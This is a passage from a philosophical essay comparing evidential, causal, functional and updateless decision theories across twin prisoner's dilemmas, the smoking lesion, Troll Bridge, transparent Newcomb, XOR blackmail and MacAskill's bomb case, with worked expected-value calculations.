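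An agent who uses the method for her own choice escapes this problem. If she could prove that she won't produce a certain output, she could also prove that this output would lead to the best outcome. She would then produce it, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, she never finds such a proof. But then the method works because she can't rule out any option in advance, which is much like the uncertainty that EDT requires.

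Soares and Fallenstein ended up unsure whether questions about logical counterfactuals are meaningful. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares were more hopeful and called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that FDT needs only a narrow class of such suppositions.

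The comparison with mathematicians seems to support EDT at least as much as FDT. Someone who explores the consequences of an unproved conjecture doesn't know that it is false, just as an undecided agent doesn't know that her procedure won't output "cooperate". It is much harder to suppose something one has already disproved, but an agent needs to do this only if she already knows what she will choose.

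In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT. The agent would condition on the sentence "my procedure outputs a" instead of intervening to make it true:

E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

They don't adopt this formula because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the sentence is false. They therefore allow that a finished version of FDT might not use interventions. For an undecided agent who knows she faces an exact copy, the formula gives the same values as ordinary EDT.

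### Schwarz's alternative supposition

Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is possible because some possible agents do choose A. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume she is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed in everything she supposes, but he finds no explanation of why she should.

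Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer him when they discuss a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined her actual function, so imagining that she uses another one doesn't change the prediction. To change it, she must also imagine that anyone predicting her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. Likewise, if she imagines that only she uses a different function, her copy's choice stays the same and defecting gains her $1,000.

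But Schwarz's supposition doesn't have to be about the player alone. If she conditions on being the kind of agent who cooperates, she learns that her copy is of that kind too. She could also suppose that someone wrote the original program differently before it was copied, which would change both players through ordinary causes. Neither supposition involves a mathematical falsehood, and both favor cooperating. The falsehood seems necessary only if she insists on intervening and there is no shared origin to intervene on, as with the calculators that humans and aliens built separately.

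Schwarz has other worries about impossible suppositions:

- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT's output had been "defect", the copy would have defected and would also have cooperated.
- An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her probabilities are then incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from more basic rules about preference, applies to FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes coherence.
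- If FDT gave a different output in this problem, it might also give different outputs in other problems. The agent could then end up choosing an act here because of its advantages somewhere else.

Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid the third worry by giving each input its own variable in the diagram, so that changing one output doesn't change the others. But they would be stipulating the kind of answer that a theory of logical counterfactuals ought to provide.

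### Whether cooperating is insane

Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane" in three problems, including a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. They get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess, though he agrees that those who stay silent fare better.

Schwarz's argument is about blackmail. Under FDT, a victim shouldn't pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to receive threats. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid the threat. Even if this reply is right, it doesn't apply to Twinky, because she hasn't seen what her clone did, and as far as she knows, both of them may stay silent. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. In the twin case, calling cooperation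 insane seems to add little to the causal argument for defecting.

He also suggests another way to design agents who cooperate: make them care about one another. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her than confessing. When the clone stays silent, they serve a total of two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, they serve ten years either way. An engineer might well prefer this solution, but it replaces the selfish agents in the dilemma with agents who care about each other.

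Schwarz denies that followers of FDT always do better. In his main example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT with the same father would have no children and be happier.

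Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, objects that this problem punishes people for following FDT, not for what they decide. The father follows FDT whichever theory his son follows. If the son who follows CDT had a father who also followed CDT, the father would have chosen not to have children, and the son would probably not exist. The twin dilemma avoids this imbalance because each agent plays against a copy of herself.

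Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz finds the standard biased, because "depends" could mean different things to different theorists. A causal theorist can say the twin dilemma isn't fair, since the agent's payoff depends on what the copy does, which she can't affect. Comparing winnings can't settle the dispute unless the two sides agree on what depends on the agent.

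### Whether the theories can be compared

Some critics think that FDT shouldn't be scored against CDT and EDT. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* quotes the view that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". In support of this view, one could argue that FDT changes what counts as the agent. CDT and EDT evaluate the choice of a person in one room, while FDT evaluates the choice of an algorithm that runs in both. If the agent is the algorithm, the twin dilemma has only one player, who must choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000 in each room. Any sensible theory would then recommend cooperating.

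To illustrate the objection, suppose that a "genetic decision theory" treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. Its followers cooperate with their identical twins, expecting the twins to do the same, and by their own standards they do better than followers of CDT. But nobody would conclude from this that a person is her genes.

One reply is that genetic decision theory makes false predictions. Identical twins often choose differently, and someone who cooperates with a twin who defects gets nothing. Two runs of a deterministic program on the same input never differ. We can therefore check whether the things a theory treats as one agent act alike, and FDT passes this test while the genetic theory fails it. A critic can accept this and still say that the dispute should then be about which things act alike, not about which theory's followers get richer.

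The critic is right that higher winnings don't show that the agent is an algorithm. But we can compare winnings without deciding what an agent is. Two followers of FDT leave with more money than two followers of CDT. So do two followers of EDT, although each thinks of herself as one person in one room.

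## Correlations that do not come from shared reasoning

EDT and FDT agree about an exact copy, so arguing for one over the other requires a different case. Supporters of FDT usually start with correlations that do not come from shared reasoning. EDT takes these correlations into account, while FDT ignores them unless the agent's act causes them.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer, and 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer too. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

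Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If the agent conditions on her act in the ordinary way, she gets:

- EU(smoke) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000
- EU(refrain) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

The simplest form of EDT therefore tells her to refrain. A much weaker correlation would have the same result. Altair works through a similar case, in which a parasite makes people both ill and fond of cats, and finds that EDT recommends the pleasant act only if:

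s / B > P(illness | act) − P(illness | no act)

Here s is the value of the pleasure and B is the harm of the illness. With the smoking figures, s / B is 0.001, so the agent refrains if smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Schwarz writes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on Ahmed's defence of EDT, that almost everyone agrees this is the wrong advice. Refraining can't remove the lesion. A follower of CDT assigns cancer the same probability whichever act she considers, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead. A follower of FDT also smokes. Her diagram has no arrow from the output of her procedure to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't depend on any calculation of what she will decide.

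In Newcomb's problem, her diagram does have an arrow from that output to the prediction, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares support this combination by asking which commitments a follower of CDT would want to make. She would commit to taking one box before the prediction, just as she would commit to cooperating before anyone copied her. But she would never commit to giving up smoking, however early the offer came, because quitting would not make her any healthier. Even by causal standards, then, committing early can help with a predictor but not with a lesion.

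### What the agent knows about her own desires

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sensible follower of EDT would smoke. His argument, the tickle defence, starts by asking how the lesion gets people to smoke. If it works by making them want to, the agent can notice that she wants to (the "tickle") before she does anything. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by affecting what they want or believe.
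2. The agent knows what she wants and believes before she chooses.
3. Given that knowledge, smoking tells her nothing more about whether she has the lesion.
4. Her probability of cancer is therefore the same for both acts, and smoking is better by $1,000.

Suppose she notices a craving, and 90% of people with this craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. Her probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%. She already has this bad news from the craving, so smoking gives her no further evidence of cancer. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000.

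A lesion might also work without any noticeable craving. Eells therefore appealed to a more general kind of tickle, which he called a metatickle and which *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains as a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person do something only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it look best. If she knows what those beliefs and desires are, she already has all the evidence about the common cause that her act could give her.

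The defence fails if she doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares build this ignorance into their formal model, where the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has and she can't tell which. They agree with Eells that this is contrived. They also admit that the model gives a follower of EDT false beliefs. In a population of people like her, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

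### Whether self-knowledge also separates the copies

The tickle defence may also remove EDT's reason to cooperate with a copy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor presumably works from the agent's beliefs and desires, just as the lesion works through them. Eells concluded that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Richard Jeffrey applied similar reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that by the end of deliberation, a prisoner who knows his own preference knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. If so, a careful follower of EDT defects.

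To see what this argument requires, let g be the difference that the agent's act makes to her confidence in the other player:

g = P(other cooperates | she cooperates) − P(other cooperates | she defects)

Let g be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, minus the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. With the standard payoffs, the expected value of cooperating under EDT exceeds that of defecting by 1,000,000g − 1,000 dollars, so EDT recommends cooperating only if g is more than 0.001. Eells and Jeffrey expected g to disappear as the agent came to understand her own mind.

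Skyrms showed that even on their assumptions this need not lead to the causal answer. Huttegger explains the problem using Newcomb's boxes, but it is the same for two prisoners. Suppose g shrinks towards 0 as the agent approaches certainty about what she will do. While she is undecided, g is large, so she leans towards cooperating. As she becomes surer of cooperating, g falls until the two acts are tied at g = 0.001. If she became any surer, defecting would look better and she would become less sure again. She ends up almost certain to cooperate but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she starts nearly certain that she will defect, she ends up defecting.

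Eells answered that people feel pressure to make up their minds, which would push the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT, because impatience is not among the preferences the theory uses. He proposes instead that g shrinks as the agent deliberates, regardless of how certain she is of her act. It then always falls below 0.001 eventually, and she takes both boxes. He allows that the two theories can still disagree when someone doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

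All these models assume that g can shrink while both acts are still open, which can't happen with an exact copy. Whatever the agent learns about herself, the copy will act as she does. As long as she is unsure what she will do, her act is therefore evidence of what the copy will do, and g stays at 1. If she becomes certain of her act, g becomes undefined rather than falling to 0.

The twin dilemma also leaves little for a tickle to reveal, because the agent knows from the start that she wants dollars, that the payoffs are those in the table and that the copy has the same beliefs and desires. She could even have a printout of the program they both run. She doesn't know the program's output on this input, or the steps that lead to it, such as which argument will occur to her next and which one she will find convincing. She can find these out only by doing the reasoning, and by then she has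 made her choice. The copy's choice depends on all of these steps, whereas the lesion affects only what she wants when she starts.

Someone can therefore accept the tickle defence for lesions and still cooperate with copies. Ahmed does something close to this, since he endorses the defence but also defends taking one box. The possible positions are:

| | Smoking lesion | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
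| **EDT, not knowing her own desires** | Refrain | Cooperate |
| **EDT, as Eells and Jeffrey understood it** | Smoke | Defect |
| **EDT, knowing her desires but not her decision** | Smoke | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Smoke | Defect |
| **FDT** | Smoke | Cooperate |

The third and fifth rows are the same. Eells's answer is more plausible for two people who only want the same things and deliberate separately, because most of what each has yet to learn about herself is not shared with the other.

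### Decisions, slips and cosmic rays

Jeffrey later added a requirement to EDT, called ratification. The agent distinguishes between deciding on an act and performing it, since her hand might slip and she might perform a different one. She may choose an act only if, supposing she has decided on it, performing it looks at least as good as performing any alternative. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* classifies ratification as a conservative revision of EDT, and metatickles as a defence of EDT without revision.

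Suppose she has decided not to smoke. That decision may be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, but the evidence would be the same if she then smoked by accident, and she would be $1,000 better off. Refraining therefore fails the test. If she has decided to smoke, she is still $1,000 better off smoking than refraining, so smoking passes.

Whether cooperating passes the same test depends on whether she can slip while her copy doesn't. If she can, cooperating fails. Once she has decided to cooperate, her copy has almost certainly decided to cooperate too, so she would get $1,001,000 by slipping and $1,000,000 by not slipping. But if the two programs match at every step, any slip in one room also happens in the other. Slipping after deciding to cooperate would then get her only $1,000, because both players would defect, while slipping after deciding to defect would get her $1,000,000,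 because both would cooperate. In that case, cooperating passes and defecting fails. If no slip is possible at all, the test requires her to condition on something that can't happen.

Real machines fail separately, and then ratification favors defecting however rare the failures are. A follower of EDT who wants to cooperate can answer that she should condition on her decision, because that is what she is settling, not whether her hand will slip. In the earlier example of one-in-a-thousand slips, deciding to cooperate is worth $999,001 and deciding to defect $1,999. Spohn's separate node for the decision has a similar role, but here the agent only conditions on the decision and doesn't need to intervene on it. She doesn't need a logical counterfactual either, because a decision is a physical event in a brain or a computer.

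This answer also helps with the cosmic ray problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares devised to show that EDT goes wrong even in an easy choice. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her and she loses $900 overall, so under EDT she takes the $1. Her belief is accurate, but only because she acts on it. Followers of CDT and FDT would ignore the correlation and take the $100, which would make the belief false.

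The problem disappears if she conditions on her decision. A ray is no more likely to strike after she decides on the $100 than after she decides on the $1, so deciding on the $100 is better by almost $99. A critic could suppose instead that the ray interferes with the decision itself. Even then, the agent takes the $100 as long as she thinks she is at least about nine times as likely to settle on it by reasoning as to be hit by a ray. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, the chance that she reasons her way to the $100 needs to be only about one in a hundred million.

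An agent who starts out undecided will easily meet that condition. But if she became more certain than that of taking the $1, EDT would keep telling her to take it, for much the same reason that Spohn gives about extreme prior probabilities. CDT and FDT handle this case better. The example doesn't show that they are better at telling lesions from copies, though, because the trouble comes from her being nearly certain what she will do before she has thought about it.

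### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski came to think of another puzzle as "the real smoking lesion". He describes it in *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. A program gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through a stream instead. If the program crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the program gets −10.

The program in the simplest version chooses by looking for proofs in ordinary arithmetic of what each act would yield. The troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. The program can reason about itself like this:

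1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something better, so I have proved two different payoffs for the same act.
3. Arithmetic is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a statement of the form "if there is a proof of X, then X" can also prove X. The program therefore proves that crossing yields −10, so it wades through the stream instead.

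A program that relies on proofs can't be sure that its own logic is sound, so its caution might be excusable. Demski's more serious objection is to a program that follows EDT and could weigh the risk. This program is certain of whatever it can prove. It also has a "chicken rule": if it gives an act probability 0, it performs that act. The rule prevents it from proving in advance what it will do, so that it can always condition on each of its acts. The troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses because of this rule. An argument like the one above leads the program to conclude that crossing yields −10. Because it is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

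This closely parallels the lesion case. In both, a hidden fault (a lesion or an inconsistency) would lead the agent to perform the act and would also cause the harm, so the agent avoids the act as a sign of the fault. Self-knowledge doesn't help, because the program's reasoning about itself leads it not to cross. Experience may not help either, since Demski describes a learning program that could cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

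One reader replied that the reasoning is sane. The program should not cross if crossing would show that it had proved its own consistency, because only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski finds this less obvious. A chess player can't call a move insane until she has worked out where it leads. Otherwise she might avoid the move only because she would have to be insane to play it.

A better reply for EDT is that much of the problem comes from the chicken rule. EDT itself doesn't tell an agent to perform an act because she is certain she won't. Demski agrees that all his examples use some version of the rule, but he warns against just dropping it. Without it, programs that can prove they won't do something would be exposed to the misleading proofs that result, which are a much more common problem than trolls. He suggests that we may need a full account of logical counterfactuals.

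FDT doesn't yet have such an account. A follower of FDT crosses if somebody gives her a diagram in which the soundness of arithmetic doesn't depend on what she does. But Troll Bridge began as an objection to a proposed theory of logical counterfactuals, so it isn't a problem for EDT alone. The second version may not be a fair test by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the troll reacts to why the program crosses as well as whether it does. Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, also finds it unclear what to conclude from the puzzle, although theorists usually credit the causal form of updateless theory with the right answer.

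### Paying for better news

Troll Bridge comes closest to a case where EDT cooperates with copies but still gets a lesion problem wrong. However, it depends on a special rule for avoiding certainty, and the medical version depends on an agent who doesn't know what she wants. So there seems to be no clear case where EDT does both with realistic beliefs. EDT does go wrong in one case, though, because of the same correlation that makes it cooperate.

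*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a prisoner named John. His captors have secretly tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he goes through two rounds, each with a red or green light. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

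Paying has no effect on the coin. But if John pays now, he learns that he also paid in the first round if he saw red then. This may be the second round, in which case the light could be red only because he paid. So the red light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture, while CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar.

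The brightness matters because of a dispute about self-locating belief. On one view, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once. In the original version, his probability of torture would then be about 84% whether or not he pays, so he would have no reason to pay. If one light is bright and the other dim, he never has the same experience twice, so that view no longer changes the result.

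The tickle defence can't help John, because he already knows his desires and what matters is what he actually chooses. A ratification requirement would probably stop him from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein distrust such requirements because sometimes no available act satisfies them. They also think the case turns the "Why ain'cha rich?" question against EDT, since people who pay face torture just as often as people who don't, and have less money.

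Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the example still works if the memory loss is replaced by a twin who is sure to make the same choice as John. The correlation then comes from shared reasoning, and John is right to believe that his twin pays if he does. His mistake is to pay for a change in what the red light indicates. They think XOR blackmail, in which a follower of EDT pays because of a predictor's letter, is weaker support for the same charge.

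John can avoid the mistake without a logical counterfactual if he uses ordinary conditional probabilities to choose a policy before he sees any light, and then keeps to it. At that point, his probability of torture is 50% whether his policy is to pay or not, and paying can only cost him money, so he would choose not to pay.

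## Copies who have seen different things, and choices made after the facts are known

John avoids his mistake by deciding how to respond to a red light before he sees one. Copies face a similar problem when one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies plays first, and the second hears the first one's choice before making her own. The payoffs are standard, and both copies know these rules in advance.

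If the second player hears that the first cooperated, defecting gets her $1,000 more. A follower of CDT defects, and so does a follower of EDT, because her own act is no further evidence of what her copy did. The first player can work this out, so she expects nothing from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting. She defects, and then the second player does too. Two followers of EDT therefore get $1,000 each, when they would have received a million dollars each if they had chosen at the same time with the same information.

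Before the toss, both players would have liked a policy of cooperating when they play first and returning cooperation when they play second. This policy gives each of them a million dollars, but only if the second player keeps to it after learning that the first has cooperated, as an updateless agent does.

### Two full boxes

Gary Drescher's 2006 book contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Her predictions are right 99% of the time. If the second box is empty, the agent may as well take the $1,000, so the only question is what to do when both boxes are full. The two policies have these ex ante values:

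- Take one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

But once the agent sees the money, taking one box is worth exactly $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth $1,001,000. Her choice is no longer evidence of what the second box contains, so a follower of EDT takes both, like a follower of CDT. A predictor who understands this will nearly always leave the second box empty.

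A follower of FDT takes only the box with the million, even when she can see that both boxes are full. She asks what her procedure should output when its input is "both boxes full". If she supposes that it outputs "take both", she must also suppose that the predictor foresaw this and probably left the million out, in which case she would not see two full boxes.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same form. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. She values her life at $1,000,000. The driver's help corresponds to the million in the box, and paying him corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Once they reach the city she is already safe, so she keeps the money if she follows either CDT or EDT. The driver can usually tell this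 in advance, and then he leaves her in the desert.

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this difference comes from how the stories are told, since refusing to pay betrays someone who has saved your life. Carlsmith, who would pay, suggests a version without this complication. In it, the driver is a mean, unconscious machine that demands that the agent burn the money, then destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine.

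Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. But a follower of EDT who is about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, while a follower of FDT would have no use for one. The follower of EDT would take one box if she couldn't see, and could expect about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 if she could see.

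### A letter that brings good news

In these problems EDT and CDT fail together. XOR blackmail is a problem in which EDT goes wrong and CDT doesn't. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and also predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

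- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

Suppose the agent receives the letter, which explains all this. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. Knowing her own desires doesn't help her, so the tickle defence fails. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a ratification requirement doesn't stop her from paying either.

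The figures in the original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, show how expensive this can be. A program that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends a message of the same kind, asking for $100 million. In millions of dollars, the expected losses under the two policies are:

- Pay if the message comes: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
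- Refuse if the message comes: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

A supporter of EDT could point out that, among people who have received the termite letter, those who pay are better off than those who refuse, since no payers have termites and all refusers do. This is true only because of how the predictor chooses whom to write to. Among all homeowners, termites are equally common in those who would pay and those who would refuse, and only the first group gives the predictor money.

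An updateless agent doesn't refuse every such demand. Carlsmith describes a more aggressive predictor who writes to everybody once a year and puts termites in the houses of those she predicts won't pay. Paying then costs $1,000 a year and refusing costs $1,000,000, so paying is the better policy. EDT recommends paying both predictors, and CDT recommends paying neither once the letter has come. The updateless agent pays only the aggressive predictor, because only she decides whether to plant termites by predicting whether it will pay.

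### Separating the two changes

FDT changes CDT in two ways, by varying a function's output and by not updating, and we can use the problems above to tell which change produces which result. The grid below leaves out logical counterfactuals. Its rows separate ordinary conditional probability from causal intervention, and its columns separate agents who update from agents who don't.

| | Updating | Updateless |
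|---|---|---|
| **Conditional probability (EDT)** | Cooperate with an exact copy; take both full boxes; don't pay the driver; pay the XOR blackmailer | Cooperate with an exact copy; take one box; pay the driver; refuse the XOR blackmailer |
| **Causal intervention (CDT)** | Defect against an exact copy; take both full boxes; don't pay the driver; refuse the XOR blackmailer | Refuse the XOR blackmailer; cooperate, take one box and pay the driver only if the copying or the prediction is still to come when she judges her policies |

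FDT agrees with updateless EDT on all four problems.

Updateless CDT's recommendations depend on timing because it considers only what a policy causes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost him and a trading program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. If he has not yet obtained the program's code, a policy of refusing to pay causes him not to release the virus, so updateless CDT recommends refusing. If he already has a copy of the original code, no policy the program adopts now can affect that copy, so updateless CDT recommends paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such a program might even spend $49 million to prevent someone from changing it into one that refuses.

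Updateless EDT doesn't have this problem, because it treats the agent's policy as evidence about any copy of her, no matter when the copy was made. A policy π prescribes an act π(x) after each observation x. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected value, E(V | π), and then does π(x) after observing x. This differs from ordinary EDT only in that she conditions on a policy instead of an act, and doesn't condition on x when she compares policies. As with acts, she only needs to be uncertain which policy her program will select.

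This is close to how the idea began. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Wei Dai's theory as taking an evidential approach, unlike Yudkowsky's causal timeless decision theory. Dai still prefers conditioning. In comments on *Comparison of decision theories* (riceissa, 2019), he calls it simpler and more elegant, and says he knows of no compelling argument for FDT's diagrams. Soares recalled that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

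Varying the output of a function can't replace the other change, which is to choose a policy without updating on what the agent has observed. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $499,500. Yet riceissa lists timeless decision theory as refusing to pay, although it varies the output of a function just as FDT does. It refuses because it updates on the coin, and after tails, paying can no longer earn the $1,000,000.

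So most of what FDT adds in these problems comes from choosing policies in advance, and an agent can do that with conditional probabilities. FDT may still have an advantage where a lesion affects which policy people adopt, or where the agent is already certain of her policy, because in those cases EDT has the same difficulties with policies that it ordinarily has with acts.

### A guard and an inmate

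Copies can also receive different information because they have different parts to play. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, someone copies a deterministic agent, assigns one of the two at random to be a guard and the other to be an inmate, and tells each its role. They then play this game without communicating:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
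| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Each player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects. But each gets 4 more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In FDT's published equation, the agent varies only what her procedure outputs given her own observations. The guard therefore varies the output for "I am the guard", while the inmate's choice comes from the output for "I am the inmate". A program can give different answers to these two inputs without contradiction, so neither output depends on the other. According to the post, each player treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. They end up with 0 and −1.

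A policy covers both roles. Since the copies were one program until they learned their roles, they share a policy even though they no longer share their inputs. An agent who doesn't yet know which role she will have can average the payoffs of the two:

- Cooperate in both roles: (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5
- Cooperate only as the guard: (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5
- Cooperate only as the inmate: (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5
- Defect in both roles: (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5

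The post argues that even if some earlier piece of reasoning determines both outputs, this connection doesn't help an agent who intervenes on one of them, because the intervention deletes the arrow from whatever determined that output. Conditioning leaves the arrow in place, so an EDT agent who knows she is the guard can still take her own cooperation as evidence that the inmate will cooperate. With these payoffs, she cooperates if her match probability is above 5/7, and the inmate's threshold is the same. Ordinary EDT, despite updating, may therefore do better here than FDT as interpreted in the post.

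Yudkowsky and Soares had partly anticipated the problem. In a footnote to their paper, they say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and that this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents. After a reader pointed out the footnote, the post's author added a note that the objection may not apply to the preferred version.

The post's argument may not apply even to the published version of FDT, because it works only if the guard counts her payoff as the guard and ignores what she would have got as the inmate. When Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate the transparent boxes, they average over the full and empty cases, whichever one the agent sees. If the guard averages over the two roles in the same way, cooperating as the guard raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 3.5 if the inmate's output is "cooperate", and from −0.5 to 0.5 if it is "defect". She should then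 cooperate, without needing to consider whole policies. The post acknowledges that the published formulas don't make clear how far FDT updates.

A simpler example on the *Updateless Decision Theory* page shows why choosing acts one at a time can fail even for an agent who doesn't update. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. She gets the money she asks for only if a simulation of her, shown the other side of the coin, gives the same answer. If she thinks the simulation will say "$10" with probability r, asking for $10 is worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r). She asks for $10 if r is above 2/3, and the simulation may do so for the same reason. An agent who compares whole policies always asks for $20.

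The best policy may have the copies act differently. Dai found a flaw in his first version of updateless theory by considering two numbered copies who do best if one answers "A" and the other "B". That version makes both answer "A". The corrected version chooses a policy that gives a different answer for each number.

In the guard's game, both players benefit from the shared policy even after they know their roles, but in other games only one of them does. Suppose that the guard can give up $1,000 so that the inmate receives $1,000,000, and the inmate has no choice to make. Before the roles are known, a policy of giving is worth $499,500 to an agent who is equally likely to end up in either. But a guard who cares only about herself gets nothing for her $1,000, and she isn't returning a favor or encouraging one. If she applies EDT once she knows her role, she keeps the money. If she reasons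 updatelessly, she gives it up, so selfish copies who reason this way treat each other almost as if they cared about each other.

### The case for using what one knows

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that choices of this kind violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. He thinks that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each of her acts will yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. Leaving $1,000 in a transparent box violates this principle, and so does paying the driver.

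His main example has much higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation led her to expect that the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining what she did.

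CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the bomb. An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, whereas taking the right-hand box always costs $100. The left-hand policy is therefore better in advance unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Updateless EDT recommends the left-hand box for the same reason. The objection is therefore to updatelessness, and it does not apply to an agent who cooperates with an exact copy before she knows what the copy has done.

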